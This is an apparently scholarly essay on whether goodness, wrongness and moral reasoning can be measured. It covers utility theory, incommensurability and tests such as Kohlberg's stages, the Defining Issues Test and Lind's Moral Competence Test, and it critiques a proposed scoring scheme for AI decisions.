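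The recipe depends on two conditions. Completeness means that for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* is at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*. A committee that preferred reporting to a private word, a private word to silence, and silence to reporting would violate transitivity, and no three numbers can satisfy *r* > *w* > *s* > *r*. For any finite list of options, the two conditions guarantee a function *f* such that *x* is at least as good as *y* exactly when *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*y*).

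The resulting scale is only ordinal, so the numbers don't show whether a private word is closer to silence or to reporting.

### What sums and differences require

Length has more structure because people can lay rods end to end, which measurement theorists call concatenation. Concatenation behaves like addition in that the order of the rods doesn't affect the total length, and adding the same third rod to each of two others doesn't change which is longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Helmholtz, Hölder and Campbell proved that an ordering and a concatenation with suitable properties are enough for an additive scale. On that scale, "five metres" means as long as five one-metre rods laid end to end.

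It is less clear what would play this role for goodness. The obvious candidate is two good or bad things both happening. But G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that a crime and the pain of punishment may each be bad, while a crime followed by punishment is better than the crime alone. If badness were a negative number, adding the punishment would make the total lower, not higher. A defender of addition could fix the sum by counting the fit between crime and punishment as a third, positive item, but someone who may always add another item can make any judgement look additive.

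John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to give differences a meaning without joining things together. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944, with the proof in the 1947 edition), they considered a person's preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Besides completeness and transitivity, they required two further conditions, which textbooks now usually state as follows:

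- Continuity: if *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*, then some lottery between *x* and *z* is exactly as good as *y*.
- Independence: if *x* is better than *y*, then a lottery that gives *x* with some probability and *z* otherwise is better than one that gives *y* with that probability and *z* otherwise.

If all four conditions hold, there is a function *u*, called a utility function, such that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility, weighted by probability. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, so it forms an interval scale, like degrees Celsius.

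In the best of three outcomes in the nurse's case, she reports and the colleague retrains. In the middle outcome, she stays silent and nothing more happens. In the worst, she stays silent, the colleague repeats the error and a patient dies. We can assign the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If she regards the middle outcome as exactly as good as a lottery with a 90% chance of the best and a 10% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The difference in utility between the worst and the middle is therefore nine times the difference between the middle and the best, and this ratio stays the same whatever zero and unit she chooses.

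The conditions exclude some moral views. Someone violates continuity if they think that no risk of a patient's death, however tiny, is worth accepting to spare the colleague embarrassment. But such a scale is still possible when one good is superior to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that some amount of one thing may be better than any amount of another while the difference between them has a precise size. For instance, if *n* pleasant afternoons are worth 1 − (½)ⁿ in total, their value approaches 1 but never reaches it, so a friendship worth 2 is better than any number of them.

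### Do the numbers measure goodness?

So far *u* describes what somebody prefers. John Harsanyi tried in 1955 to get from such preferences to ethics. He assumed that each person's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the preferences used to judge what is best for society do too, and that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is as well. He proved that the social utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. If the error affects only the patient and the colleague, the formula is

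*W* = *a*·*u*(patient) + *b*·*u*(colleague).

The theorem falls short of proving utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, because it doesn't fix the weights *a* and *b*. Each person's utilities have an arbitrary unit, so someone could double the colleague's numbers and halve *b* without changing any social preference. Saying that the patient's loss is greater than the colleague's requires some other way to compare the two people's well-being.

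Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, raised the deeper objection that the theorem represents preferences by a sum but doesn't show that the things being summed are amounts of well-being. In the example above, the outcomes had utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1. Suppose their true goodness is the square of these numbers: 0, 0.81 and 1. The same preferences then follow if we average the square roots of goodness. The lottery gets 0.9 × √1 + 0.1 × √0 = 0.9, and the middle outcome gets √0.81 = 0.9, so they still tie. But the step from worst to middle is now only about 4.3 times the step from middle to best, instead of 9 times. Both descriptions fit the same preferences over lotteries, so we can't use those preferences to tell which is correct.

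John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) applies the theorem's conditions to the relation "better than" instead of to anybody's preferences, so a person who prefers what is bad for her no longer distorts the numbers. Broome also tentatively answers the objection by arguing that people have no clear idea of how much better one thing is than another apart from how that difference weighs against other differences, and that lotteries are one place where people weigh them. If amounts of good get their meaning from this weighing, then utility measures good, and the squared version only relabels it.

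Broome's answer is attractive if nothing else gives meaning to "nine times as much better". It is less convincing to someone who thinks that amounts of good have another source, such as the intensity and duration of pleasures. She can ask whether it is right to be cautious with good itself, accepting 0.81 for certain instead of an expected 0.9. This seems to her like a real moral question, but it has no content on Broome's proposal.

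The independence condition is also disputed. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients with equal need. Giving it to the first patient is as good as giving it to the second, so under the standard conditions tossing a coin is no better than choosing one of them. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin is better because it gives both patients a chance. Broome replies that a patient who dies without having had a chance suffers an unfairness, so the outcomes with and without the coin toss are not the same. This preserves independence, but somebody must then judge which differences between outcomes matter morally before using the theorem to assign numbers.

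### Two careers and a small improvement

All these results require completeness, and many philosophers think that goodness lacks it. In their introduction to the essay collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Andersson and Herlitz call the small-improvement argument the most influential case for this view.

Ruth Chang's example in the same volume is a choice between a career in investment banking and one in interior design. Suppose that neither is better than the other. If they were equally good, any improvement to the banking career would make it better than design. But a slightly larger yearly bonus improves the banking career and doesn't seem to make it better than design. So the two careers were not equally good.

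Giving each career a single number therefore can't represent these judgements. Let *f*(*B*), *f*(*B*⁺) and *f*(*D*) be the numbers for banking, banking with the larger bonus, and design. Because neither original career is better, *f*(*B*) can't be greater or less than *f*(*D*), so the two are equal. The larger bonus is an improvement, so *f*(*B*⁺) > *f*(*B*), and therefore *f*(*B*⁺) > *f*(*D*). This contradicts the judgement that banking with the larger bonus is not better than design. More decimal places would not help, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is greater.

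Joseph Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. He called the possibility of improving one option without making it better than the other "the mark of incommensurability". He also thought that some relationships partly consist in refusing certain comparisons. In his view, someone who would consider exchanging time with a spouse for money has misunderstood what marriage involves. If he is right, the people who value such time most may not answer a questionnaire that asks for its price.

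Chang argues instead that the careers are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her argument starts from a poet and a novelist whom nobody can rank. A terrible novelist is plainly worse than the poet, so those two are comparable. Many small improvements, each in a single respect, would turn the terrible novelist into the original one, and it seems odd that one of them should make the novelist incomparable with the poet. Critics such as Luke Elson suspect that this is like arguing that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else.

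Broome holds that the comparison is merely vague. "Red", for example, has no sharp boundary, and some purples are neither definitely redder than a given orange nor definitely less red. Broome adopts the standard theory, on which a vague claim is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, or way of making its vague words precise.

A small model shows how this would work. Suppose banking scores 9 for pay and 3 for creativity, and design scores 4 and 8. Let *w* be the weight on pay and 1 − *w* the weight on creativity, and suppose that any *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 is an acceptable sharpening of "better career". Banking is then worth 3 + 6*w* and design is worth 8 − 4*w*, so banking is better when *w* is above 0.5 and design is better when it is below. If the bonus raises banking's pay score to 9.5, banking is better when *w* is above about 0.476, but design is still better at the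 acceptable weights below that. The model reproduces the pattern of the small-improvement argument, even though the careers have ordinary numbers on each sharpening. On this view, the argument's mistake is its first premise, because it is not definitely true that neither career is better.

On the vagueness view, the problem resembles definitional uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a vague measurand. A careful report would have to keep the whole set of weightings, because a range for each career would leave out how the careers compare at each weight. Banking is worth between 5.4 and 6.6 without the bonus and between 5.6 and 6.9 with it. These ranges overlap, even though banking with the bonus is better at every weight.

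Broome and Chang also disagree about what people may do. Suppose someone chooses design over banking with the bonus, and the next day gives up design for banking without the bonus. She ends up with a worse career than the one she first turned down. In the model, her first choice is acceptable only if *w* is no more than 0.476, and her second only if *w* is at least 0.5, so no single weight permits both. Broome concludes that she has definitely done something wrong, even if neither choice was definitely the wrong one. Chang thinks the purpose of hard choices is to leave people free to change direction in this way, even if they end up worse off.

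Chang also points out that people can settle a vague matter by stipulation. If it is vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and no question remains. But someone who decides to call banking the better career still doesn't know which career is better. This is a strong objection to treating the choice of *w* as a choice about how to use a word. It is weaker against a view on which the acceptable weights reflect moral considerations, though a defender of that view has to explain why those considerations leave more than one weight acceptable.

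Neither side has a decisive argument. Broome once relied on a general principle about vagueness that would have left no room for other kinds of incommensurability, but he now accepts a counterexample from Elson. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) shows that a formal model can contain vagueness and several types of incommensurability at once. People who compile scores can still produce useful results without settling the matter, by calculating a score under every defensible weighting and reporting only the comparisons that come out the same each time. Raz and Chang could accept those comparisons too, although they would deny that one of the weightings might be the right one.

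### Does wrongness come in degrees?

Goodness has an obvious comparative, "better". People also compare wrongs, saying that murder is a worse wrong than breaking a promise, although wrongness seems more like a yes-or-no matter, since an act is either permissible or not. Thomas Hurka examines such comparisons in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* (2019). On his account, a more seriously wrong act calls for more guilt and, other things equal, deserves more blame. People also have more reason to avoid it when they are unsure what is right.

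In *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* (2013), Martin Peterson makes the more radical claim that rightness itself can be partial. If one act produces more well-being and another produces more equality, each may be somewhat right and somewhat wrong. Hurka's seriousness, by contrast, grades acts that are already fully wrong. The two scales would therefore measure different properties, so anyone who scores "how wrong" an act is has to specify which one they are measuring.

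A sceptic can accept most of the comparisons without accepting degrees of wrongness. Perhaps only the reasons against an act vary in strength, and the act is wrong once they are strong enough, just as an exam has marks but a candidate either passes or fails. The nurse who asks whether she may stay silent wants a yes or no answer. On Peterson's view, the answer is the degree to which silence is wrong, and she still has to decide how to act on it.

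One simple way to quantify seriousness is by how far an act falls short of the best available one. Suppose reporting is worth 10, a private word 8 and silence 4. Their shortfalls are 0, 2 and 6, so silence is three times as serious as a private word. This ratio is meaningful even if goodness has only an interval scale. Doubling every value and adding 5 gives 25, 21 and 13, with shortfalls of 0, 4 and 12, so silence is still three times as serious.

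The mathematics is sound, but the moral assumption is doubtful. Someone who saves 99 people when she could just as easily have saved 100 falls one life short of the best outcome. So does someone who murders one person for no benefit, yet few people would call these wrongs equally serious. A view that distinguishes killing from failing to save needs a measure of seriousness that involves more than subtracting amounts of good.

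Another option is conjoint measurement, in which researchers rank combinations of several features and work out a scale for each feature from the ranking. Rizza describes a psychological example in which rats' performance depends on food deprivation, the size of the reward and earlier learning. The formula adds the numbers for deprivation and reward, then multiplies the total by the number for learning. Someone could try the same with wrongs, ranking acts by the harm they cause and the victim's consent. A purely additive formula would fail if full consent makes a small boxing injury morally harmless, because the formula would still count the injury. Multiplying the harm by a factor that falls to zero under full consent would handle that case. The approach is promising because the ranking could refute the formula, but it would still begin with someone's judgements about which acts are worse.

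### Comparing strengths across moral theories

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss how a person should choose when unsure which moral theory is true. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons in favour of an option. When amounts of choiceworthiness can be compared across theories, they recommend choosing the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighted by how likely each theory is to be true.

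Suppose the nurse thinks it 60% likely that only the consequences matter and 40% likely that she has a strict duty to be open with patients. On the first theory, a private word scores 10 and reporting scores 0. On the second, the scores are reversed. A private word has the higher weighted average, 6 to 4. But the unit of each theory's scale is arbitrary. If she doubles the scores for strict duty, she changes nothing within that theory, yet reporting now has the higher average, 8 to 6. To use these averages, she needs both an interval scale for each theory and a way to compare a unit on one scale with a unit on the other.

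Some comparisons of this kind seem possible. A person who comes to believe that animals' pain matters as much as people's usually concludes that hurting animals is worse than she had thought, not that hurting people is less bad. Her view about people stays fixed, so it provides a common reference point for comparing her old and new views. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also argue that two theories could rank everything alike while one attaches higher stakes to everything. Critics find it hard to see what this difference would be, since both theories recommend the same acts.

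Where the theories' scores can't be compared, the three philosophers propose adjusting the scales so that each theory's scores are equally spread out. With only two options, this always favours the more probable theory, here the one about consequences. The rule treats the theories equally, but it ignores the possibility that breaking a strict duty would be a grave wrong while disregarding the consequences would be a minor one. For theories that only rank options, they suggest a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in the ranking. These methods help people decide, but the points and adjusted scores don't measure the strength of reasons on a scale that the theories share.

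### What would the number be about?

If someone says that silence is three times as serious a wrong as a private word, philosophers disagree about what the "three" describes.

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. If someone says that one act is three times as wrong as another, realists take the number to describe a feature of the two acts, and think a whole society could get it wrong. They can treat the conditions of a representation theorem as claims about this feature. If wrongness has no ratio structure, the "three times" claim is false. A thermometer measures temperature by responding to it, but realists disagree about whether wrongness causes anything. If it doesn't, they have difficulty explaining how a rater's judgement tracks it.

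Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people would accept from a suitable standpoint or under a fair procedure. A number assigned to an act would then describe the procedure's result, such as how strongly the people affected could object to the act. This makes it easier to explain how anyone could find the number, since people can try to carry out the procedure. However, if the procedure yields only "permissible" or "impermissible", there is no hidden amount of rightness or wrongness for a finer instrument to detect.

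According to expressivists, someone who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude such as disapproval, not primarily describing the act. Expressivists could naturally take "three times as serious" to express disapproval three times as strong. A psychologist could then measure the strength of the disapproval, but that strength would be a descriptive fact about the speaker. Many expressivists add that people can still call moral claims true, and that calling a claim true means roughly the same as making the claim.

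Michael Smith raised a problem for this suggestion in 2002. The nurse may be certain that a small lie is slightly wrong and only fairly confident that silence is gravely wrong. Her judgements differ both in confidence and in how wrong she thinks each option is, but disapproval seems to have only one kind of strength. An expressivist must find a second dimension in the attitude, or the number will mix confidence with degree of wrongness. Questionnaires carry the same risk even for people who aren't expressivists, because a nurse who ticks "6 out of 7" for wrongness may mean that the act is very wrong or that she is fairly sure it is wrong.

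### Testing one proposal: decisional value scores

Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024), in *Decisional value scores*, propose numbers for the ethics of decisions by AI systems, by people, and by people who use AI. They score either a single decision or all of a system's decisions, as a total, an average or the proportion that meet a standard. For the content of a decision they combine utility *U*, other ideals *V*, respect for rights *R* and fairness *F*. Leaving aside a weight on fairness, their formula is

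score = *F* × *R* × (*aU* + *bV*),

where users choose the weights *a* and *b*. *R* is 1 if the decision respects rights. If it doesn't, the decision gets a null score, which marks it as unacceptable whatever its benefits. As a general rule, they suggest that fairness below 0.8 should also produce a null score.

Multiplying utility by fairness requires a utility scale with a meaningful zero, so neither a ranking nor an interval scale is enough. Take two decisions with *V* at zero and *a* at 1. One has a utility of 10 and a fairness of 0.8, so it scores 8, while the other has a utility of 7 and a fairness of 1, so it scores 7. If the zero of the utility scale is moved so that both utilities rise by 10, the scores become 16 and 17, and the order reverses. Waters and colleagues can reply that utility means benefits minus harms, so zero means no net benefit. That works only if they say what the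 benefits and harms are compared with, such as what would have happened under a different decision.

Negative utilities cause another problem. A harmful decision with a utility of −10 scores −10 if it is perfectly fair but −9 if its fairness is 0.9, so making it less fair improves its score. Elsewhere the paper suggests subtracting small amounts of unfairness, which would avoid this result.

The null score fits the view that benefits can't justify violating rights, although the proposal lets users relax it when enough is at stake. But two decisions that violate rights get the same null score even if one is far more serious, so the scale can't grade the wrongs that Hurka compares. It is also unclear how to include a null score in an average.

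The authors try the method on decisions about criminal suspects and prisoners, made by people, by risk-assessment software or by both together. They assign a utility of 1 to an accurate risk score, 5 to an accurate bail decision and 10 to an accurate parole decision, and the negative of each to an inaccurate one. They give every type of system a fairness of 0.75, plus or minus 0.25. Taken at face value, 0.75 would make all nine combinations of decision-maker and decision unacceptable, including those with no software, because it is below their threshold of 0.8. But the range runs from clearly unacceptable to perfectly fair, so the estimates don't yet show any difference in fairness between the systems.

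The paper defines transparency as a product of three parts, but its published scores for three language models from 2023 and 2024 are averages. The last column below gives the product, with every weight set to 1, to show how the choice of formula can affect the scores.

| Model | Accessibility | Explainability | Explorability | Average (published) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 0.10 | 0.0375 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00015 |
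| Command-R | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.063 |
| Llama 2 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.279 |

Llama 2 is about 11 times as transparent as Claude 3 by the average, and more than 1,800 times as transparent by the product. Both formulas give the same order here because Llama 2 scores higher on every part. The order can change when each system leads on some parts. For example, parts of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have a higher average than three parts of 0.5, but a lower product.

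Waters and colleagues describe their particular metrics as illustrations and acknowledge that the scores rest partly on their own interpretation. They also make their weights and categories explicit, which lets other people dispute them. They lack evidence that the numbers reflect a structure in people's considered comparisons, but some of that evidence would be easy to seek. If a right parole decision is worth 10 and a right bail decision is worth 5, then two right bail decisions should exactly make up for one wrong parole decision. Researchers could ask judges, prisoners and victims whether they accept that exchange.

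## What do tests of human moral reasoning and deliberation measure?

Many tests of moral reasoning go back to Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage classification of the reasons people give for their moral judgments. The stage depends on the kind of reason, not the verdict, so two nurses at the same stage can disagree about whether to report a colleague's harmless error.

| Stage | Main concern | A reason to report | A reason to stay silent |
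|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | "I'll be in trouble if they learn that I knew." | "The manager will be angry with me." |
| 2 | Self-interest and fair exchange | "She would report me." | "She covers for me, so I cover for her." |
| 3 | Approval and relationships | "A good nurse is honest with her team." | "Friends don't inform on each other." |
| 4 | Law, rules and social order | "Hospital policy requires a report." | "Investigating errors is the manager's job." |
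| 5 | Rights and fair procedures | "Patients never agreed to have errors hidden." | "This hospital denies staff a fair hearing." |
| 6 | Universal principles | "Every patient is owed the truth." | "Nobody should suffer as a warning to others." |

Kohlberg called the first two stages preconventional, the next two conventional and the last two postconventional, or principled. In his Moral Judgment Interview, people heard stories such as the one about Heinz, whose wife will die without a drug he can't afford. They said whether Heinz should steal the drug and why, and the interviewer pressed them with counterarguments. A trained scorer then assigned their answers to a stage.

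Kohlberg assumed that a person's moral thinking forms a structured whole and that everyone moves through the stages in the same order. *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires* (Lind, 2021) reports that Kohlberg accepted a scoring method as valid only if its results agreed with both assumptions, and that he revised the method several times when they didn't. At first, scorers read all of a person's answers and chose the best-fitting stage. Later they scored each answer separately, and counted a lower-stage idea as higher-stage if the person had expressed it as part of a higher-stage one. Critics objected that such rules made people look more consistent than they were and protected the theory from refutation.

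Revising an instrument and a theory together can be legitimate, as it was when physicists developed thermometers. Kohlberg's team also wrote the final scoring manual from a small part of their interviews and then applied it to the rest. In their 20-year study of 58 boys and men, published in 1983, participants moved down a stage in only about 4% of comparisons between successive interviews. This supports the fixed order of stages, at least for American males. But the final manual had no criteria for Stage 6, because no interview in the study clearly reached it. The top of the scale is therefore a philosophical ideal rather than a stage Kohlberg had observed. He accepted that the scale had a normative side, and wrote that he had to explain philosophically "why a higher stage is a better stage".

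### Ranking what matters: the Defining Issues Test

Interviews are slow to conduct and score. In the 1970s the American psychologist James Rest replaced them with a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test. For each story, the respondent chooses an action or "can't decide", rates the importance of 12 statements, and ranks the four most important. Most statements express considerations typical of one of Kohlberg's stages. A few sound impressive but are meaningless, and researchers use them to detect people who respond to lofty wording. Others express hostility to the established order, and researchers leave them out of the main score.

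Suppose the nurse's case were one of the stories, and a nurse ranked these four issues highest:

1. whether patients can agree to treatment if staff hide errors (principled)
2. whether hospital policy requires a report (Stage 4)
3. whether the colleague would get a fair hearing (principled)
4. whether the other nurses would still like her (Stage 3)

The four ranks are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, but only principled issues earn them. She gets 4 + 2 = 6 points out of 10, or 60%. Her average over all the stories is her P-score, where P stands for "principled".

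The P-score measures how much importance people give to principled considerations relative to the other considerations the test supplies. It doesn't directly measure how well they argue, since they never write an argument. Rest had a good reason for this design, because people can often recognise an important consideration before they can put it into words, so an interview can underrate a thoughtful person who speaks badly.

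On the Defining Issues Test, someone who ranks a story's 12 statements at random scores 33.3% on average if four of them are principled, and 25% if three are. With three, even a perfect ranking earns only 90%. Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, cite surveys with average scores of about 20 for junior high school pupils, 30 for senior high school pupils, 40 to 46 for college students and average adults, and 53 to 63 for graduate students. Someone answering at random would therefore score about as well as a typical senior high school pupil. A pupil who scores 20 is below chance because he prefers the other statements, and it would be wrong to conclude that he has half the moral reasoning of someone who scores 40.

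The points for each rank are a convention too. A person who ranks a principled issue first and no other principled issue in the top four scores 40%, while a person who ranks principled issues second and third scores 50%. If the ranks were worth 6, 2, 1 and 1 points, the first person would score 60% and the second 30%. Large differences between groups will probably remain after such changes, but a gap of a few points between two people may not.

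### Rating the other side's arguments: the Moral Competence Test

Georg Lind, a psychologist at the University of Konstanz, thinks no single answer can reveal how someone reasons. *From Donders’ Dilemma to Objective Internal Assessment* (Lind, 2017) describes two imaginary people who both give a Stage 6 argument the highest possible rating. One likes it because it supports her opinion, and the other because she thinks it is a good argument. Only their ratings of other arguments can distinguish them.

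Lind's Moral Competence Test has two stories. In one, workers break into their company's offices to find evidence that managers have been listening in on staff. In the other, a doctor gives a dying patient the fatal overdose she asks for. Respondents say whether each decision was right, then rate six arguments for it and six against it on a scale from −4 to +4. Each set of six has one argument for each of Kohlberg's stages.

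The C-score is the percentage of the variation in a person's 24 ratings that comes from the stage of the arguments. Each stage has four arguments. Let *x* stand for each rating, *m* for the person's average rating overall, and *m*ₛ for her average rating of the four arguments at stage *s*. Then

C = 100 × Σ 4(*m*ₛ − *m*)² / Σ (*x* − *m*)²,

where the upper sum runs over the six stages and the lower one over the 24 ratings. The table gives four simple patterns for a person who treats Stages 4 to 6 alike as "high" and Stages 1 to 3 alike as "low", and who responds in the same way to both stories.

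| What drives the ratings | High, her side | High, other side | Low, her side | Low, other side | C-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage only | +3 | +3 | −3 | −3 | 100 |
| Agreement only | +3 | −3 | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Mostly agreement | +3 | −1 | +1 | −3 | 20 |
| Stage only, low preferred | −3 | −3 | +3 | +3 | 100 |

In the third row, she rates high-stage arguments two points above low-stage ones, and arguments on her own side four points above those on the other side. The variation due to stage is 24 × 1² = 24 and the total is 6 × (3² + 1² + 1² + 3²) = 120, so C is 20. Lind reports that group averages are rarely above 30. He also thinks that people's own moral principles begin to influence their behaviour in experiments once C exceeds 20.

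Passing this threshold with a score slightly above 20 doesn't by itself show that someone was weighing the quality of arguments, because random answers can score as high. If somebody shuffled her 24 ratings at random, differences between the six stages would be expected to account for 5/23 of the variation, which gives a C-score of about 22. Real respondents seldom answer at random, though, and strong partisans score well below 22.

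The last row of the table shows that a person who consistently prefers appeals to fear and self-interest can also score 100. Lind can reply that such people are rare, since in his studies people with higher C-scores also prefer the higher stages more clearly. Still, researchers have to check which arguments a person preferred before they treat a high C-score as a sign of good moral reasoning.

By moral competence, Lind means being able to settle problems and conflicts in line with moral principles, by thinking and talking them through rather than resorting to violence, deceit or submission. This is narrower than a capacity to act or answer well for morally appropriate reasons. He holds that his test measures people against their own principles, whereas Rest used an external standard. This is only partly right, because the test groups arguments by Kohlberg's stages. Suppose a nurse judges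 every argument by how well it protects the weakest person involved. If the arguments that do this were scattered across the stages, her C-score would be low, however faithfully she followed her principle.

It is also debatable whether agreement should have no influence on the ratings. Someone who is sure the doctor acted wrongly may rate every argument for the overdose low because she thinks they all fail. A good listener can recognise a serious argument for a false conclusion, so Lind is right to test for this ability. But to get a perfect score, someone has to give two arguments at the same stage exactly the same rating, even if she thinks one succeeds and the other fails.

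Lind's main evidence that the stages capture moral quality is that people nearly always prefer them in Kohlberg's order. Six kinds of argument can be ranked in 720 ways, so he puts the probability of a chance match at 1/720. This is evidence against random preferences, but it doesn't rule out that people prefer the higher-stage arguments because they sound more educated, which would produce the same order.

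### Answering as a political radical

Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone argued in 1983 that differences in adults' scores on the Defining Issues Test reflect political identity more than moral development. They gave the test to left-wing, moderate and right-wing students, and the left-wing students had the highest P-scores. The students then took the test again, answering as either a conservative or a radical would. Right-wing and moderate students who posed as radicals raised their P-scores.

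If the test measured the highest level of reasoning people can manage, they should not have been able to raise their scores by answering from a different political perspective. Emler and his colleagues concluded that conservatives understand principled considerations but don't choose them because they don't want to be associated with them. Markoulis (1989), in *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, tested this idea in a different political culture by having 75 politically active students and graduates complete a measure of moral reasoning from their own political perspective and from a contrasting one. The results again supported Emler's interpretation.

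Rest's colleagues had several replies. In a 1975 experiment, students told to give the most principled answers they could did not raise their scores, although those told to do badly lowered theirs. This makes simple faking unlikely, but it also fits Emler's view, because a conservative who tries to look principled will choose what she regards as good principles. She learns which statements earn points only when she is told to answer as a radical. A better reply is that people can recognise what a radical would say without understanding it well enough to use it. Stephen Thoma and colleagues also argued in 1999 that the scores still carry information about moral development after researchers control for political attitudes and verbal ability.

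These replies show that the test doesn't measure politics alone, but they leave Emler's criticism of individual scores mostly unanswered. If a conservative nurse scores 35 and a radical one 50, the gap could reflect understanding, political views or both. To separate the two influences, researchers would need to test how well each nurse understands the principled statements, for instance by asking her to explain them in her own words.

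The Moral Competence Test is harder to distort through political role-play, though the evidence comes from Lind, who designed the test. He reports that the instructions Emler used did not enable people to raise their C-scores. This makes sense because people who pose as radicals change which side they take, whereas a higher C-score requires giving good ratings to arguments for the side they oppose.

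### Gilligan's charge of bias

*In a Different Voice* (1982), by the psychologist Carol Gilligan, argues that Kohlberg built a theory of human development on interviews with boys. Gilligan described two 11-year-olds discussing Heinz. Jake reasoned that a life is worth more than property, so Heinz should steal the drug. Amy worried about what would happen to the couple if Heinz went to prison, and thought he should talk with the druggist and find another way. Jake's answer scored higher on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan thought Amy was using a different kind of moral reasoning, concerned with care and relationships, which was wrongly scored as immature.

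This charge combines a claim about scores with a claim about what the scoring leaves out. The claim that women score lower has not held up well. In 1984 Lawrence Walker reviewed 108 samples of people who had taken Kohlberg's interview or a similar measure, and found clear sex differences in only eight. In 1986 Thoma combined 56 samples, totalling over 6,000 people, who had taken the Defining Issues Test. Women scored slightly higher than men, but sex accounted for less than half of one per cent of the variation in scores.

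Some evidence suggests that women and men approach moral problems differently, but the difference is small. In a meta-analysis of 113 studies, Sara Jaffee and Janet Shibley Hyde (2000) found that women used care reasoning more than men did, by 0.28 of a standard deviation, and men used justice reasoning more, by 0.19. If care reasoning follows a bell curve in both groups, a difference of 0.28 puts about 61% of women above the average man, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

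Equal averages don't refute the claim about omission, because a test could undervalue care equally in women and men. In the nurse's case, someone might think mainly about how to tell the colleague without humiliating her and how to keep the team willing to speak up. Kohlberg's scorers could place this reasoning at Stage 3, among reasons about approval and relationships. Whether it deserves a higher grade depends on how important care is in good moral reasoning. Kohlberg later accepted that his stages describe reasoning about justice and don't cover all of morality. This is a reasonable response to the objection, but it means that neither a P-score nor a stage measures moral reasoning in general.

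### Do people with higher scores behave better?

In 1980 Augusto Blasi reviewed about 75 studies that compared moral reasoning with behaviour such as cheating, helping and delinquency. Around three quarters found that people who scored higher on moral reasoning behaved more morally. The relationship was usually moderate. Correlations in this kind of research are typically about 0.3, which means that the scores account for about 9% of the variation in behaviour.

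Some comparisons between groups give larger differences. Geert Jan Stams and colleagues combined 50 studies in 2006 and found that juvenile delinquents scored about three quarters of a standard deviation below other young people. The average young person without a record would therefore score higher than about 78% of the delinquents. These studies can't show that immature reasoning leads to crime, since living among offenders or in an institution could also affect how young people reason.

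Lind makes much stronger claims, and lists helping people in distress, keeping contracts, obeying the law and blowing the whistle among the behaviours for which moral competence matters. He also reports that people's moral competence can decline if they don't use it for a long time, which conflicts with Kohlberg's theory that it develops in one fixed direction.

A moderate correlation with behaviour may be about what we should expect from a test of moral reasoning. A nurse can reason well and still stay silent because she is afraid of losing her job. A test that predicted behaviour perfectly would probably also measure courage, fear and habit.

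Researchers also have to decide which behaviour is moral before they can test the connection. This is easy for cheating in an exam but not for the nurse's choice, where people at each of Kohlberg's stages can support either action. If nurses with high scores reported colleagues less often, one researcher could conclude that the test had failed, and another that good reasoners had noticed how unfairly the hospital treats people who make mistakes. Lind says his test is for research and for evaluating teaching methods, and warns against using it to make decisions about individuals.

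### Scoring deliberation between people

Hospital committees and parliaments decide moral questions as groups. A group can deliberate well even if no member would score highly alone, because one person may supply a fact that another has missed.

Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger, Markus Spörndli and Jürg Steiner published the Discourse Quality Index in 2003. They based it on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that people should settle disputes by the force of the better argument. A coder reads a debate speech by speech and picks out the parts that contain a demand, a proposal about what the group should or shouldn't do. The coder records whether others interrupted the speaker, how well the speaker justified the demand, and whether the justification appealed to the common good or to one group's interests. The coder also records how respectfully the speaker treated other groups and opposing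 arguments, and whether the speaker offered a compromise.

The code for justification has four levels, from 0 to 3. Suppose a hospital committee is discussing whether nurses must report harmless errors. "We should require reports" gets 0, because the speaker gives no reason. "We should require reports, because safety matters" gets 1, because the speaker doesn't explain how reports would improve safety. A speaker gets 2 for adding that reports reveal which drug labels confuse staff, so the hospital can replace them before an error harms somebody. A second complete justification, perhaps about patients' right to know, raises the level to 3.

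These codes are much more specific than "good" or "poor" deliberation, which helps different coders reach the same result. The developers tried the index on a debate in the British House of Commons and reported high agreement between two independent coders. But agreement doesn't establish that the codes measure quality, just as it didn't for the two raters who both rewarded long essays. A speaker can get a 3 for two complete justifications that rest on false claims. The index also leaves out sincerity, which is important to Habermas, because coders can't observe it in a transcript. It therefore measures how far a debate has the outward form of good deliberation, which is still useful to know, particularly for comparing debates held under different rules.

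The Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool applies to a different kind of text. Many American hospitals have ethics consultants who advise staff and families on hard cases and then write a record of the consultation. Robert Pearlman and colleagues at the US Department of Veterans Affairs introduced the tool in 2016. Raters look at four elements of the record:

- whether it states the ethical question clearly
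- whether it contains the relevant information about the patient and the people involved
- whether the ethical analysis weighs the important considerations
- whether the conclusions or recommendations follow and give practical help

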